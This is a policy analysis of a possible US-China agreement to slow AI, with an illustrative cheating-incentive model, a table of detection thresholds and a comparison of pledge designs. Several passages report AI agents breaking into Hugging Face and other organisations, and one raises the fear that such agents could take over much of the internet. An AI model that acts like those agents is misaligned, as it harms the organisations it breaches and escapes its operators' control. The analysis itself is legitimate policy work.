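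The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind all backed Amodei, but this support has a selection problem. OpenAI and Anthropic were ahead of their competitors at the time, and a leader gives up less by slowing down if everyone behind it slows down too. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that Beijing will not accept a pacing deal that keeps it permanently in second place. Scher and colleagues have the opposite worry, admitting that their own plan would give up the American lead. Both can be right, because a speed limit preserves the gap between two countries, while a fixed ceiling lets the one behind catch up.

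The worked model shows how much the expected gain from cheating matters. Its *detection threshold* was 11% a year when undetected cheating was worth 5 and restraint was worth 3. Now suppose a government believes that one year of secret progress would give it a decisive lead, and values that lead at 30, as much as keeping the promise for ever. It gains 27 at once by cheating and loses only 18 if exposed. The threshold rises to 150%, and since no chance can exceed 100%, the government would cheat even if it were certain to be found out. The real position could be worse, because the model assumes that the other side can respond after exposure, and by then it might be too far behind.

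The table shows what lowers the threshold. All its values are invented, and they assume that the cheat would be 200 worse off if it lost control of its own system. In the last two rows, the cheat has to work in secret before it gains any advantage, and exposure during that time ends both the project and the agreement.

| Situation | Detection threshold |
|---|---|
| Ordinary weapon, cheating pays 5 | 11% |
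| Decisive lead, cheating pays 30 | 150% |
| Decisive lead, domestic cost of 1 | 144% |
| Decisive lead, 5% chance of losing control | 86% |
| Decisive lead, 10% chance of losing control | 22% |
| Decisive lead, 10% chance of losing control, domestic cost of 2 | 11% |
| Decisive lead after one year of secret work | 48% |
| Decisive lead after two years of secret work | 30% |

Fear of one's own system has the largest effect. A 10% chance of disaster reduces the expected value of cheating from 30 to 7, and above about 12% cheating isn't worthwhile even if nobody ever notices. Scher and colleagues report similar or higher estimates of the real risk. They say that many experts put the chance of AI causing human extinction at around 10%, and that Amodei has put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10–25%.

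But the beliefs that matter are those of presidents and generals about their own laboratories. Amodei thinks that companies can build AI safely and that authoritarian states must not get there first. A government that shares both views, and regards its own engineers as careful and its rival's as reckless, will treat the danger as a reason to hurry. Experience may change such views more than argument does. The July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents was one of two developments that convinced Amodei the industry had to slow down.

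Domestic law and reluctant staff discourage cheating (*k* in the model), but they make little difference to a government that expects a decisive lead. A *k* of 1, which halved the threshold for an ordinary weapon, only lowers it from 150% to 144% here. The same pressures matter a lot once fear has reduced what a government expects to gain by cheating. A law like the one Amodei proposes would make a secret breach a crime as well as a diplomatic embarrassment, and American voters might support it. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) cites a poll that October in which 64% of American adults said AI was developing too fast. The pressure would be uneven, as it was with biological weapons, because a Chinese engineer who objected to a secret project would have fewer courts, newspapers and legislators to turn to than an American one.

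### Would cheats be exposed, and would they pay?

Staff who speak out also make exposure more likely. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning about the dangers of AI, which Alberto thinks helped bring such worries into the mainstream. His resignation and the employees' letter show that some people in the industry will risk their careers over safety. But neither case involved revealing a state secret, and a government running a forbidden project would choose its staff for loyalty and threaten leakers with prison.

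The chance of exposure also depends on how many people are involved. If each person on a project had a 0.1% chance of exposing it in a given year, a team of 500 would have a 39% chance of exposure that year, and a team of 20 would have a 2% chance. So a large industrial effort would be risky to hide, while a small group working on algorithms might be fairly safe. Even 39% is optimistic for a closed society. The Soviet biological programme employed up to 65,000 people, and no defector gave Western governments a full account of it for about fourteen years.

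The break-ins of 2026 give some evidence of how events come to light without inspectors. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) dates the attack on Hugging Face to 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI worked out on 20 July that its own agents had probably done it. METR, a group that tests AI systems, published an independent account of the agents' behaviour on 26 August. The public therefore knew about the attack within days but waited about six weeks for a detailed outside explanation.

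Anthropic's own cases took longer to disclose. On 30 July, at least three months after the first of them, the company disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during faulty tests dating back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, July 2026).

That is much faster than in the Soviet case. But the Hugging Face attack had a victim with its own security staff, and both companies chose to publish what they found. Algorithm research has no victim to discover it, and neither does a laboratory's use of models to design their successors. The yearly chance of exposure also cannot be calculated from these incidents, because nobody knows how many others have stayed secret. OpenAI needed a week to discover that the attackers were its own agents, so a government accused of an AI attack might sincerely deny it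 and still be wrong.

Three months may also be too long. In September Amodei worried that agents as badly behaved as those in July might be able to take over much of the internet within six to twelve months. Daley points out that if a system detects a forbidden training run only after somebody has trained and copied the model, other states get information but no warning. The last two rows of the table show the value of earlier exposure. If a decisive lead takes two years of secret work, a 30% yearly chance of discovery is enough, provided discovery comes in time for the other side to respond.

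It is not obvious how a government should respond to cheating. It could threaten to restart the race, but if it stopped because it thought racing was deadly, it may not want to carry out that threat. The United States could cut off supplies of advanced chips, but it already restricts sales to China, and Amodei wants it to keep those restrictions. It could more usefully offer to relax some controls while China kept the agreement and restore them if China cheated. That would give China something to lose, although critics would object that the chips would help China if it cheated. Daley recommends that the parties agree in advance on what counts as a serious breach and what the consequences would be, such as closer inspection or the loss of access to each other's markets.

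### Would governments relax, or stop at a pledge?

*Silly* calls it "national suicide" to rely on an enemy's promise not to use AI for weapons, and asks how anyone would detect a breach before the weapon was used. This is a blunt version of the false assurance objection, and it assumes that a country that signs an agreement will rely on it. American officials currently show very little trust in China. The administration has promised to win the AI race, and Amodei proposes talks but also calls for tighter controls on chips and stronger protection against the theft of models. A promise from Xi would probably not persuade either the administration or Amodei to stop watching China.

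The greater difficulty with AI is that hedging against a rival's cheating can come close to breaking the promise. A country that has given up biological weapons can stockpile vaccines without making any weapons, but a country that has promised to slow its AI research may feel that it needs a system as capable as the one its rival might build. If both countries hedge in that way, the agreement limits neither of them.

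Some hedges avoid this problem. Governments can collect intelligence on foreign chip purchases, strengthen hospitals and power grids against attack, and keep chips and engineers at work on permitted projects. Scher and colleagues' draft would allow existing chips to remain in use. They acknowledge that this would let a cheating state move quickly, whereas a country without chips or the means to make them might need a decade or more to rebuild. But the chips would also let an honest state catch up if it learned of the cheating in time, which makes the agreement less frightening to sign.

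Settling for too little is more dangerous with AI than it was with biology. Diplomats have talked about inspecting biological laboratories since the 1990s, and a fermenter is about as hard to inspect now as it was then. AI may become harder to inspect every year, as algorithms improve and chips spread to more places. If a vague declaration satisfied public demand for two years, counting chips could stop working before governments agreed to anything stronger. On the other hand, governments have not chosen a vague promise over a treaty that was ready to sign. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their plan does not exist.

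### Three ways to write the promise

The American and Chinese presidents could, for example, announce a promise not to let AI systems design more capable successors without human approval. A bare pledge like this would take a few days to negotiate and reveal no secrets, so it would avoid Daley's loop of fear and suspicion. It would give both countries' engineers a public rule to cite, and it would address the argument that governments can't wait for perfect verification. But it would not restrain a government that expects a decisive lead, or keep a government from relaxing too much.

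Continuing to hedge after signing a pledge reduces the danger of false assurance, and the earlier formula for the value of a pledge can be used to estimate by how much. Suppose the rival would break the limit with a probability of 60% if nobody signed, the harm from a breach would be 100, and the honest side loses 5 by restraining itself. If a bare pledge leads the honest side to drop its guard, adding 30 to the harm from cheating, signing is worthwhile only if it cuts the probability that the rival cheats to about 42%. If hedging holds the extra harm to 5, the probability only has to fall to about 52%. The pledge still has to change the rival's plans, but by much less. Each government would also have to say openly which precautions it was keeping, since a secret one would look like cheating.

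Governments could also tie the pledge to a dated plan for verification. For example, they might agree to test chip monitoring at one site in each country within a year and to have procedures for large training runs within two. Researchers have already set out much of the groundwork. Daley wants short rounds of joint testing, and warns that the scientists who did the same for the nuclear test ban took two decades. Leklem and Maheshwari propose a monitoring network that would use data about electricity, chip exports and cloud computing, and would trigger inspections automatically so that no government would have to accuse a powerful one. They also point out that nuclear and chemical inspectors earn roughly $80,000–130,000 a year, while a senior AI engineer may earn several times that, so hiring inspectors with enough expertise would require higher salaries.

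This design answers the complaint that a pledge takes the place of something better, and it partly answers Wasil and colleagues. A deadline has little effect if nothing happens when it passes. The working group on the biological convention missed its deadline at the end of 2025 and carried on. An AI pledge could instead lapse unless both governments renewed it, so a government that blocked the tests would lose the other's restraint. The drawback is that both sides would know when the race could resume and would be tempted to prepare for it.

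The plan would also verify only part of what the pledge forbids. Two years of testing might show how to monitor a large training run, but probably not how to monitor a conversation between four researchers and a model. Governments would still have to guard against violations they couldn't detect and hope that someone reported them. An expiry date makes least sense for a promise not to design biological weapons with AI, because the convention's ban is permanent and a related promise that expired after two years could suggest that the ban was temporary too.
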